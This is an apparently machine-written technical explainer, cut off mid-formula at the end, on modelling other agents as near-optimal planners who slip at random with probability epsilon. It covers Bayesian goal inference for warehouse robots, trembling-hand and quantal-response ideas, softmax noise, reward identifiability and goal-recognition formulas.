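# Modelling other agents as good planners who sometimes move at random

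## What the model assumes and why a planner needs it

A planner is a program that chooses actions by working out their consequences. When other agents move through the same space, those consequences also depend on what the others do, so the planner has to predict their actions. The usual starting assumption is that the other agents are planners too, and that each takes the most efficient actions to reach its goal. But people, robots and trained software sometimes act less efficiently than that. The simplest correction is to assume that each agent follows its best plan, except that at every step it has a small probability, epsilon (ε), of making a random move instead.

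Game theorists, experimental economists and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) arrived at some version of this model for quite different reasons. In multi-agent planning, it is mainly used to keep a planner from becoming certain of something false.

### Two robots and two shelves

Warehouses run large numbers of autonomous robots, and finding collision-free paths for them is a research field, which *AI Buzzwords Explained* (2017) briefly introduces. Usually a central program plans every path. Suppose instead that two robots belong to different companies and neither can read the other's plans. Robot B stands in the middle of a long east–west row on an open floor, with a shelf at each end. B is heading for one of the shelves, but Robot A, the planner, does not know which. A needs to cross the row three cells east of B, so the two could collide if B is heading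 east.

At each time step, each robot chooses one of five actions: north, south, east, west or wait. Together they have 5 × 5 = 25 possible joint actions. The *state* is the positions of the two robots. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always step towards the east shelf" or "pick any of the five at random". A *Markov game* consists of the agents, the states, the actions open to each agent, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agents' simultaneous actions, and a reward for each agent. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) credits the definition to Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994.

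If A knew B's policy, A's problem would be much easier, because B would then amount to a part of the environment that moves with known probabilities. Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s leads to s′ when A does a and B does b, and π(b | s) for B's policy. From A's side, the chance of reaching s′ by doing a is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

and A can hand these numbers to any planning method made for a single agent. The policy that comes out, the one with the highest expected payoff against the predicted B, is A's *best reply*.

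A does not know π, but it can list one candidate policy for a B that wants the east shelf and another for a B that wants the west shelf. Researchers call such a hypothesis about another agent a *type*. A starts with a belief, say 50–50, and revises it after every move with Bayes' rule. The new belief in a goal is the old belief times the probability of the observed move under that goal, divided by the sum of the same products over all goals.

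*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses the same set-up on a larger scale. Its planner controls one agent on a grid and receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for any collision. It treats every empty cell as a possible goal for each opponent (30 per opponent on the smallest map) and computes shortest paths to all of them. It then needs a probability for each move an opponent might make, including moves off those paths, and it uses ε to assign one.

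### The formula

Take an agent with m available actions, one of which is best. With probability 1 − ε it does what it planned. With probability ε it drops the plan and draws one of the m actions uniformly, the planned one included. That gives

- planned action: 1 − ε + ε/m
- each other action: ε/m

For a robot with m = 5 and ε = 0.1, the planned action has probability 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, and each of the other four has probability 0.02. A single random move made in place of the planned one is a *slip*. The random draw sometimes lands on the planned action, so an observer sees deviations at a rate lower than ε. This *deviation rate*, δ = ε(m−1)/m, is 0.08 here. The difference between δ and ε is larger when there are fewer actions, and with only two, δ is half of ε.

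The agent is perfectly rational at ε = 0, while at ε = 1 it takes each action with probability 0.2, regardless of its goal. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) call the latter a "no-information model" in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*.

The formula takes a good deal for granted. B keeps one goal throughout and chooses from the current state alone, which Zhu and Lin concede is a strong assumption, since it rules out opponents that learn during the game. Slips are independent of each other and equally likely in every state. They also land on a disastrous action as readily as on a harmless one. (Zhu and Lin's own random part is a step to a random adjacent cell, a small variation on the uniform draw.)

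### What goes wrong at ε = 0

Suppose B wants the east shelf but first moves one step west because a wheel slipped or a controller misfired. It then drives east as planned. The table shows how A's belief that B is heading east changes.

| B's move | Belief in east shelf, ε = 0 | Belief in east shelf, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| west | 0 | 0.021 |
| east | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | 0.5 |
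| east | undefined | 0.979 |
| east | undefined | 0.9995 |

With ε = 0, the model assumes that a B who wants the east shelf never steps west, so a single step west drops the true goal's probability to zero. It stays at zero because Bayes' rule can only multiply it. The next move, east, rules out the west shelf too, and the update then divides by zero. A longer list of candidates can be worse, because some wrong goal may fit both the odd move and the later ones. A then becomes certain of that goal, and no error message appears. With ε = 0.1, the odd step lowers the odds of the true goal relative to the west shelf by a factor of 46 (0.92 ÷ 0.02), and one ordinary step restores them.

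Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs are open to this failure because their belief update assumes perfect rationality. In this framework, an agent holds beliefs about both the world and the other agents. When the planner models another agent as rational, it divides the probability equally among that agent's optimal actions and gives every other action zero. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi had a good reason to model the other agent as a reasoner instead of taking the simpler option of treating its behaviour as noise in the environment. They illustrate it with a small game in which a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. Another agent may open a door and so move the tiger, which makes earlier growls less informative. A player that treats this as noise also can't learn, over repeated rounds, what the other agent tends to do. The slip model lets A still treat the other agent as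 a reasoner without giving its suboptimal actions zero probability.

Assuming ε = 0 can also make A's plans worse, even when A has the goal right. Say A knows that B is heading for the east shelf, well beyond the crossing. B should reach the crossing at step 3 and leave it at step 4, so A plans to enter at step 4. If B never slips, the plan is safe and wastes no time. With ε = 0.1, B is still in the crossing at step 4 if it has waited once and gone east three times, which has probability 4 × 0.92³ × 0.02 ≈ 0.062, or about one crossing in sixteen. Entering one step later would allow for a single wait. A step backwards puts B two steps behind schedule, so A would need to enter two steps later.

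Brittle plans like these are common in path finding. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) gives an example with three agents whose straight paths don't conflict until one starts a step late, which puts it on course to collide with another at step 4. According to *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (2016), the solvers of the time ignored delay probabilities even where users could estimate them, which often led to constant replanning or failure. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) lists mechanical problems, uncertainty about position, and people walking about as reasons real robots run late. It describes one remedy, a *k-robust* plan, which stays free of collisions even if any number of the agents run up to k steps late.

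Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners, and on their smallest map the opponents included agents that head straight for a goal and agents that act at random with a set probability. A planner that updated its beliefs after every move took 4.76 steps on average, with any collision scored as the longest route allowed. The same kind of planner took 6.62 steps when its initial belief was frozen, and one that ignored the other agent took 7.25. The unreachable minimum was 4.16. Inferring goals under a slip model therefore helped a lot here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of ε, because these planners differ in whether they update their beliefs and not in how much noise they assume.

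### Where the idea came from

In game theory the idea goes back to the German economist Reinhard Selten, who set it out in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1975. He was addressing a weakness in the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others'. Some equilibria hold only because a player is certain that a particular move will never come, which makes any response to it as good as any other, even a foolish one. Selten supposed that a player's hand might tremble, so that every move happens with at least some small probability and a foolish response lowers the player's expected payoff. An equilibrium that survives small probabilities of such mistakes is called "trembling-hand perfect", according to Econlib's biography of Selten.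 Selten let those probabilities shrink towards zero. He used the mistakes to test theories of rational play, not to estimate how often people err.

Experimental economists did need an actual rate. A theory of choice under risk predicts which of two gambles a person will take, so a single contrary answer would refute it if it were taken literally. Tests of these theories usually counted the answers that fitted and ignored any pattern in the rest. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, replaced the count with a statistical method that uses all the answers, and ran it on 23 data sets. The method assumes that people pick the wrong gamble with the same probability on every question. That probability is δ, not ε. A random choice between two options is right half the time, so a person who errs on 10% of questions has ε = 0.2. Carbone and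 Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, tested the assumption on 80 people who had each answered the same 100 questions on two occasions. They compared it with an account in which people misjudge the value of the gambles by a random amount. The constant rate generally fitted better, but the other account fitted clearly better for many individuals, and Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best account for everyone would be seriously misleading.

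In reinforcement learning the random moves are deliberate, because a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another one is better. Under the ε-greedy rule, which goes back at least to Watkins in 1989, the learner takes its top-rated action most of the time and with probability ε picks at random from all actions. This gives exactly the probabilities in the formula above. The programmer sets ε, so someone predicting a robot that is still in training might be able to look it up. One drawback, described in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, is that the rule treats all the actions below the best one alike, however promising they are. The usual alternative is softmax noise, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* to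 model how people guess the goals of moving figures.

### One number with three jobs

A planner can use ε, the probability that another agent moves at random, to describe that agent's behaviour, to keep its own inferences robust to unexpected moves, or to leave a margin for error in its plans. A value that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

As a description of B, ε is a factual claim that data can contradict. If B's logs show that it departed from its planned move in 8 steps out of 100, then ε = 0.1 is about right. But if all eight departures happened at the same awkward corner, no single value of ε describes B well, even one that matches the average rate.

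As a safeguard for inference, ε only has to keep A from ruling out B's true goal. It also covers moves that aren't slips, since B may be steering round a spill that A cannot see. A sensible value can therefore be higher than B's real slip rate, although a higher value makes A learn more slowly. An ordinary step multiplies the odds between the two shelves by 496 at ε = 0.01, by 46 at ε = 0.1 and by 6 at ε = 0.5. Leaving out the safeguard can also cause problems between agents. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied games in which agents can cooperate or defect and sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. They argue that planners which treat every executed action as intended retaliate too much.

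When planning, A uses ε as a margin to estimate how often a tight crossing will go wrong. How much that matters depends on how bad a collision is, which belongs in A's rewards. Raising ε would also make A more careful, but if the same ε is used in the belief update, A would take longer to work out which shelf B is heading for.

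## Writing down where the randomness enters

Two modellers can both set ε to 0.1 and still predict different behaviour from the same robot, because ε alone doesn't specify what the random draw includes, how often it happens, or whether the agent allows for it. Most papers cover these points in a line or two of notation that is easy to miss. Some of the choices hardly matter, but others determine whether an agent walks along the edge of a cliff or goes round.

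### The draw and the ties

In the standard formula used so far, the random draw includes the planned action. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, exclude it from the draw, so the planned action has probability 1 − ε and each other action has probability ε/(m − 1). Their ε equals the deviation rate, δ, in the standard formula. If a robot has five actions and ε = 0.1, it follows its plan 92% of the time under the standard formula and 90% under theirs. Multiplying their ε by m/(m − 1) gives the equivalent standard ε, so 0.1 becomes 0.125.

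The two versions differ little when ε is low, but they differ substantially when it is near 1. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) compares them. At ε = 1, the standard agent moves uniformly at random, whereas an agent that draws only from actions that aren't best never takes a best action. An observer who lets ε go up to 1 in the second version may conclude that a robot that always avoids the east shelf wants to reach it but is very bad at getting there. Capping ε at (m − 1)/m, the deviation rate of a purely random agent (0.8 for five actions), rules this out.

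Ties need a rule too, because on a grid they are everywhere. If B's shelf lies to the north-east, a step north and a step east are equally good. Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, fitted a slip model to the choices of 305 people who repeatedly picked among three fictitious airlines. They split the planned share evenly among the k best actions:

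- each best action: (1 − ε)/k + ε/m
- each other action: ε/m

If ε = 0.1 and north and east are the two best moves out of five, each has probability 0.47. A program that always breaks the tie in favour of east would give north a probability of 0.02 and treat a good step as a random move.

Splitting probability evenly between tied moves affects what we infer about B's goal. A step east has probability 0.92 if B wants a shelf due east and 0.47 if it wants the one to the north-east, so three steps east favour the first shelf by (0.92/0.47)³, or about 7.5 to 1. That is sensible if B picks among tied moves at random. But many path planners always expand neighbouring cells in the same order, and a B that uses one will go all the way east before it turns north, which makes the 7.5 to 1 an artefact of the even split. We could instead split evenly over shortest paths. For a shelf three cells east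 and one north, three of the four shortest paths start with a step east, so east would get three times the planned share of north.

### Slipping now and then, or random throughout

So far B has made a fresh draw at every step. The alternative is a single draw at the start: with probability ε the whole agent is random, and otherwise it never slips. Write 1{·} for a term that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The probability of a sequence of T moves is then

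- fresh draw at each step: Π_t [(1 − ε) · 1{b_t is the planned move} + ε/m]
- one draw for the whole agent: (1 − ε) · Π_t 1{b_t is the planned move} + ε/mᵀ

The warehouse robot from earlier steps west once and then drives east. With fresh draws, three steps east bring A's belief in the east shelf to 0.9995. With one draw, the step west rules out a faultless robot heading east, and the first step east rules out a faultless robot heading west. The only remaining possibility is the random robot. Its moves carry no information about its goal, so A's belief returns to 50–50 and stays there however far east the robot drives.

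The forecasts also differ. Under fresh draws, the chance that B's next five moves all go to plan is 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66. Under one draw, it is 0.90. After ten moves that fit one of the goals, the one-draw chance that B is the random kind falls to about one in 44 million, so A would stop leaving any margin. The one-draw version suits populations in which a few members are broken or not paying attention, but it is a poor model of a robot with a loose wheel.

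Orseau and colleagues combine the two. They let their agents slip at any step, and they also give a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that the thing they are watching is a "device", which has no goal and only reacts to what is in front of it. An observer that allows for both can treat an odd step as a slip and does not have to find a goal behind every movement.

### Before and after a slip

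The formula gives B's action probabilities as a function of its present state, and this quietly assumes that B replans. If it slips one row north, it plans again from there and works its way back. A robot that carries out a stored list of moves does not. With slips to the north and to the south at 0.02 each per step, a list-follower's sideways error after 50 steps has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.04) ≈ 1.4 rows, and nothing pulls it back. A would have to treat a whole band of the floor as possibly occupied. (A bad plan, as opposed to a bad move, gives a run of related deviations, which independent slips also describe poorly.)

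Whether B foresees its own slips matters more. Let Q(s, b) be the value of taking action b in state s and behaving as usual afterwards. An agent that expects never to slip again values the state at max_b Q(s, b). An agent that allows for its slips uses

V(s) = (1 − ε) · max_b Q(s, b) + (ε/m) · Σ_b Q(s, b)

and it stays away from states in which some of the available actions are terrible. The textbook section *Q-learning* illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. Each step costs 1, a fall costs 100 and sends the walker back to the start, and ε is 0.1. One learning algorithm, Q-learning, estimates values as if all later moves will be the best ones. It learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and sometimes falls off. Another, Sarsa, estimates values for the way it really behaves, slips included. It learns a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward while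 its slips last.

With four actions, each step along the edge has a 0.025 chance of a fall. This adds an expected penalty of 2.5, which is more than the penalty for the step itself. Over ten such steps, the chance of falling is about 0.22. Moving one row away from the edge adds only two steps.

If A assumes that B takes shortest paths, but B takes a detour to allow for its own slips, every step of the detour will look to A like a mistake or like evidence that B is heading somewhere else. Khosravi and colleagues assume that the people in their model know their later choices will be noisy too.

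The last of these choices is whether B picks the wrong action or picks the right one and carries it out badly. For B's own planning it makes no difference, provided B foresees the slips. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* proves this by moving the slips "inside" the environment. In the altered environment, an agent that does b gets the usual result of b with probability 1 − ε and the result of a randomly redrawn action otherwise:

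T_ε(s′ | s, b) = (1 − ε) · T(s′ | s, b) + (ε/m) · Σ_b′ T(s′ | s, b′)

If the slips are built into the environment's transition probabilities, the best result for an agent that never slips is the same as the best result for one that slips in the original environment. So a programmer can run any standard planner with the changed probabilities and get a B that plans for its own slips.

The source of the randomness does affect the evidence. If the wheels are at fault, a camera above the floor records deviations in 8% of steps, but B's log of commands contains none, so anyone who estimated ε from the log would set it to zero. Random choices and random movements also compound. A robot that redraws its choice with probability 0.1 and then redraws its movement with probability 0.1 behaves like one with ε = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

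### When costly mistakes are rarer

All these variants treat every wrong action alike. Softmax noise ties the probability of an action to its value:

P(b | s) = exp(β · Q(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(β · Q(s, b′))

At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. Suppose the agent has three actions, worth 10, 9 and −100.

| Rule | Worth 10 | Worth 9 | Worth −100 |
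|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform slips, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Softmax, β = 2.64 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Softmax, β = 0.0244 | 0.489 | 0.477 | 0.033 |
| Best action, or a softmax draw (β = 1) with probability 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Softmax (β = 1), or a uniform draw with probability 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.275 | 0.033 |

Uniform slips make the disaster as likely as the near miss, which looks wrong for almost any competent agent. The softmax rows also look odd, because a single β cannot describe an agent that is careful about small differences but still has occasional accidents. If β makes the agent take its best action as often as the slipping agent does, the disaster has probability 10⁻¹²⁶. If β is low enough to give the disaster one chance in thirty, the agent hardly distinguishes 10 from 9.

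Each of the two hybrids in the table fixes one side of this. *Dealing with uncertainty* (2023) describes the first and credits it to Wiering in 1999. It keeps ε but draws exploratory moves from the softmax distribution instead of the uniform one, which suits a learner because exploring does not waste moves on actions already known to be bad. The second uses softmax with the same minimum probability for every action, and would suit an observer who worries about accidents.

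Economists call softmax the *logit quantal response*, and the formula is the same for one agent facing fixed values. But in a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which every player responds noisily to the others' actual, noisy behaviour.

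Say A and B reach the crossing together, and each can go or wait. Waiting is worth 9. Going is worth 10 if the other waits and −100 if both go. If A were certain that B would wait, softmax with β = 1 would have A go with probability 0.731. If B goes with probability p, however, going is worth only 10 − 110p to A. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, p has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 110p)))

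which gives p ≈ 0.038. A small chance that the other robot errs is enough to turn a mostly bold player into a cautious one. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the noise vanishes, these equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria, and they fitted the model to a range of experimental data. A later paper, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), applies the noise afresh at each decision of a game with several moves. (Selten's trembles also have a cost-sensitive relative, proper equilibrium, in which costlier mistakes are much rarer.)

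The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the general form of quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the random terms. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The general form is therefore testable only with further assumptions. The one-parameter logit form is testable because it requires better actions to be more frequent by an amount that β fixes.

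*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the softmax formula for an agent that always picks the best action, so softmax does not have to represent mistakes. Each action has a random extra payoff that the agent can see and the observer cannot, for example because one aisle has a wet patch. If these payoffs follow a suitable distribution, the observer sees softmax frequencies and cannot tell from them whether B is careless or well informed.

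Softmax models also differ in how the agent accounts for its later choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two common versions. In the first, the agent applies softmax to optimal values, as if its later choices will be faultless. In the second, it uses "soft" values, which add a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a third version, which averages over the agent's noisy later choices. With β = 1, a state that offers the three actions in the table is worth 10 in the first version, 10.31 in the second and 9.73 in the third. An agent that foresees uniform slips at ε = 0.1 would value it at 6.3. The noise rule therefore affects the predicted route as well as the predicted errors.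 The slipping agent keeps away from the cliff, while the softmax agent, which almost never steps over, walks along the edge.

### What mistakes reveal about preferences

Suppose an observer wants to know how much B cares about reaching a particular shelf, as well as which shelf it wants. Let B_R(s) be the set of best actions in state s under a candidate reward R, and |B_R(s)| the number of them. For an agent that slips uniformly, the likelihood of R given the observed moves is

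L(R) = Π_t [(1 − ε) · 1{b_t ∈ B_R(s_t)} / |B_R(s_t)| + ε/m]

R enters only through the sets of best actions. Replace the values 10, 9 and −100 by 10, −99 and −100, and every term stays the same. No amount of data on how often B makes each mistake could tell the two apart. In the softmax model,

ln [P(b | s) / P(b′ | s)] = β · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, b′)]

so the frequencies measure the differences in value directly, in units of 1/β.

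In an example from *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021), Alice goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. In a softmax model with β = 1, this means the first bar is worth about 0.2 more to her than the second, since ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. In the slip model, it means that ε = 0.9 and that Alice prefers the first bar, but her preference could be any size.

In a slip model, behaviour can still reveal how strong a preference is, but only where a trade-off changes which action is best. A robot that passes a near shelf and drives six cells further to another one must value the second shelf above the first by more than six steps' worth. A robot that takes a detour round a ledge reveals something about how bad a fall would be for it. Observations like these give only inequalities, so the observer has to see the agent in many different situations to narrow down the values.

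Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of behaviour can reveal about the reward, assuming unlimited data. If an optimal agent takes every best action at least sometimes, its behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that leave the best actions the same. The slipping agent reveals no more than that, because its action probabilities depend only on which actions are best. Softmax behaviour narrows down the reward much further, leaving two ambiguities. One is *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The other moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same results for what it describes as the field's three most common models of behaviour: optimal choice and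 the two versions of softmax that Skalse and colleagues distinguish.

Both accounts treat β as known. If it is unknown, the scale of the rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the remaining ambiguity to the formula, where anything that raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount cancels out.

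A noisier agent can be more informative than a perfect one, but Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would fail for many other kinds. Suppose B really slips uniformly and an observer assumes softmax with β = 1. The observer sees the best action 28 times as often as either of the others, and concludes that both are worth ln 28 ≈ 3.3 less than the best. The observer therefore values both the action worth 9 and the action worth −100 at about 6.7.

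### Which noise to assume

Slips have the practical advantage of needing no scale of values. Zhu and Lin's planner needs only the shortest paths to each possible goal. To use softmax, Zhu and Lin would also have had to decide how many steps of delay are as bad as a collision for every opponent, and then choose β.

Modelling errors as uniform slips also makes it easier to recover from gross errors. Suppose B takes an action that is 110 points worse than the best one for its true goal, but would be the right move for a rival goal. With uniform slips at ε = 0.1, this lowers the odds of the true goal by the usual factor of 46, which one ordinary step would offset. Softmax with β = 1 lowers them by a factor of about e¹¹⁰. If each step loses B 1 point, a normal step east shifts the odds between the two shelves by e² ≈ 7.4, so A would need to see 55 such steps to recover.

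The noise level is also simpler to learn when an agent's slips are uniform, because an observer only has to count the best and the non-best actions. Orseau and colleagues left the planned action out of the draw so that they could average over all values of ε in a closed formula. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, tried to do the same for softmax. They found a compact updating rule when the agent faces a limited number of decision problems with known values. When the values can vary continuously, no summary of fixed size holds everything the observer needs.

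Softmax reflects the fact that most agents take more care when more is at stake. Even in the warehouse, its predictions are more plausible. Waiting delays B by one step and reversing delays it by two, so softmax with β = 1 makes waiting about 2.7 times as likely as reversing, while uniform slips make them equally likely. Softmax has also become the usual choice for modelling how people interpret each other's behaviour. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had players in a treasure-hunt game decide at each step whether to move or to watch another player who knew where a hidden object was. The watching times predicted by a model that assumed softmax behaviour in the other player correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted, often by a step or two, and Ying and colleagues suggest that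 they were allowing for the chance that the last move was a mistake.

This evidence doesn't settle which rule describes people better. Ying and colleagues tested whether players reason about each other's goals, and all their models of that reasoning used softmax. Carbone and Hey found no single best rule for people choosing between gambles. Khosravi and colleagues reran their airline analysis with softmax and came to the same conclusions. The choice of rule may hardly matter when the actions differ little in value. It matters most when one action is catastrophic, and in that case a uniform floor under softmax is a reasonable compromise, though it adds one more parameter.

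Some errors fit neither rule because they are not random. Evans and colleagues describe a person who sets off for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop. The person ends up with doughnuts on two of three trips. A softmax model attributes those two trips to a preference for doughnuts and the other to noise. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Raising ε or lowering β would make the first model's inference less certain, but would not change it to a preference for the café.

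### Learning the probabilities instead

An observer with enough data can drop the noise rule and estimate B's action probabilities directly, most simply by counting. If B has been in a situation n times and taken action b on n_b of them, a standard estimate of the probability of b in that situation is (n_b + 1)/(n + m), where m is the number of possible actions. Orseau and colleagues model their goalless devices this way, with separate counts for each combination of the last move and the object ahead.

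Counting works in the awkward corner, where a single ε fails. If B waits on 8 of its 10 passes through the corner, the estimated probability of waiting there is 9/15 = 0.6, whereas a slip model with ε = 0.1 keeps it at 0.02. But counting requires four free numbers for every cell instead of one for the whole floor. It also doesn't help when B starts heading for a shelf it has never visited, which is where a model of B as a planner is most useful.

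Language models offer a way to generalise from one situation to another. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of 600 questions about a person looking for things in a home. In one, Emily walks past a wine glass and opens one cabinet after another, and the task is to decide whether she is looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. The paper's method still compares hypotheses in a Bayesian way, but it judges how likely an action is, given a goal and a set of beliefs, with a language model fine-tuned on simulated household activity instead of a formula with ε or β. The method did significantly better than the general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4, which made large and systematic errors when asked the questions directly.

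*EpiAgent* (2026) goes further and trains the inference as well. A language model plays bargaining games and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game, against a copy of itself. At each turn it first guesses the other player's private information, such as the card they hold, and then uses the guess to choose its move. Since the true answer is usually hidden in real interactions, the training rewards a guess for how well it predicts what the player observes next. The agent beat prompted language models and a model trained by reinforcement learning without the separate guessing stage. Because both players are the same model, the agent has learned what a partner like itself would do, and its predictions may be inaccurate for a person or a simpler program.

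A learned predictor can also bring back the original problem. If its training data never contained a robot that backs away from its own shelf, it may give that move a probability very close to zero, and one wheel slip would again reduce the probability of the true goal to almost zero. Mixing its output with a uniform draw, (1 − ε) · P_learned(b) + ε/m, gives every action a probability of at least ε/m. With five actions and ε = 0.05, no single move could lower the odds of the true goal by more than a factor of about 96.

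## Inferring another agent's goal from imperfect actions

With even odds at the start and ε = 0.1, a single step east made Robot A 98% sure of B's goal. Observers often start with more lopsided beliefs. For example, A's records might show that B goes to the east shelf on only one trip in a hundred. If B sets off east today, the number of steps A should watch before believing that this is one of the rare trips depends on ε. This number is easiest to work out in log-odds.

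### Adding up the evidence

When A updates its beliefs after a move b, the total that Bayes' rule divides by is the same for both goals, so it cancels in their ratio:

P(east | b) / P(west | b) = [P(east) / P(west)] · [P(b | east) / P(b | west)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. After T moves,

log-odds = ln [P(east) / P(west)] + Σ_t ln [P(b_t | s_t, east) / P(b_t | s_t, west)]

Write λ for ln[(1 − ε + ε/m) / (ε/m)]. If each goal has one best action, then in the slip model

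- a move that is best only for the east shelf adds λ
- a move that is best only for the west shelf subtracts λ
- any other move adds nothing.

So A only has to count B's steps east and subtract B's steps west. The log-odds equal their starting value plus λ times this difference. Waits and the order of the steps make no difference to the result. Here the starting value is ln(1/99) = −4.60, and B has five actions.

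| ε | λ | Belief in east after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Steps needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.21 | 0.834 | 0.9996 | 0.999999 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 0.317 | 0.955 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.54 | 0.113 | 0.618 | 0.954 | 4 |

The beliefs after one step are easier to understand as counts of trips. Out of 100,000 trips, B heads for the east shelf on 1,000 and the west shelf on 99,000. At ε = 0.01, 992 of the eastbound trips begin with a step east, and 198 of the westbound trips do so by accident. At ε = 0.1, the counts are 920 eastbound trips and 1,980 westbound ones, so after seeing a step east, A should still bet on the west shelf.

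B's actual slips slow A's inference a little more. If B is heading east and slips at the assumed rate, the log-odds rise by an average of (1 − ε)λ per step, which is 6.14, 3.45 and 1.78 for the three values of ε.

The layout can matter more than ε does. If both candidate shelves lie to the east, a step east is the best move toward either, so A learns nothing about which one B wants until B reaches the nearer one. The calculation takes ε as known and B's goal as fixed. An observer who is unsure of ε can average over its possible values, and one who thinks B may switch goals has to give older evidence less weight.

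The same sum works with action probabilities from any source. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, applied it to MMToM-QA, the test about people looking for things in a home, and took the probabilities from a large language model that a smaller, specially trained one corrects. The method answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, against 93.0% for people. (The ε in their formulas stands for the error in the language model's estimates, not for random moves.)

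### Finding the best action for every goal

To use the formula, A needs to know B's best action for every candidate goal in every state that B visits. On a warehouse floor this takes little computation. One search outwards from each shelf gives the distance from every cell, and a best move is any move that shortens it. But a state can include much more than a position. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a network-security problem with about 10³⁰ states, too many to list the best actions in a table. In a problem that large, the observer has to run a planner from the states that the agent reaches.

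Ramírez and Geffner proposed an influential way to do this in 2010. Their method looks at whole plans instead of single moves. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the moves observed so far, and compares it with the cheapest plan that does not have to include them. The larger the extra cost, the lower the goal's score:

score(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · extra cost of g))

Each goal's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The planner must rerun for every goal after every new observation, so 20 goals and 50 steps require at least 1,000 runs.

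Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that this formula can become more confident as behaviour becomes less rational. Suppose both shelves are ten cells from B, the prior is even and β = 1. B takes one step east and then waits four times. After the step, the extra cost is 0 for the east shelf and 2 for the west shelf (one step there and one back), and the formula gives the east shelf a probability of 0.81. After the four waits, the extra costs are 4 and 6, and the probability rises to 0.88, although waiting gives no evidence about which shelf B wants. This happens because the 1 in the denominator pulls the two scores together when the extra costs are small but hardly matters when they are large. Masters and Sardina proved that the most probable goal always becomes more probable when the extra cost rises by the same amount for every goal.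 They also showed that a rival formula, which divides the lowest cost of reaching a goal by the lowest cost given the observations, shifts towards whichever goal has the highest cost to reach.

Their own formula drops the 1 and makes β depend on how efficient the agent has been:

P(g) ∝ exp(−β · extra cost of g), with β = [max_g (cheapest cost of g / cheapest cost of g given the observed moves)]^γ

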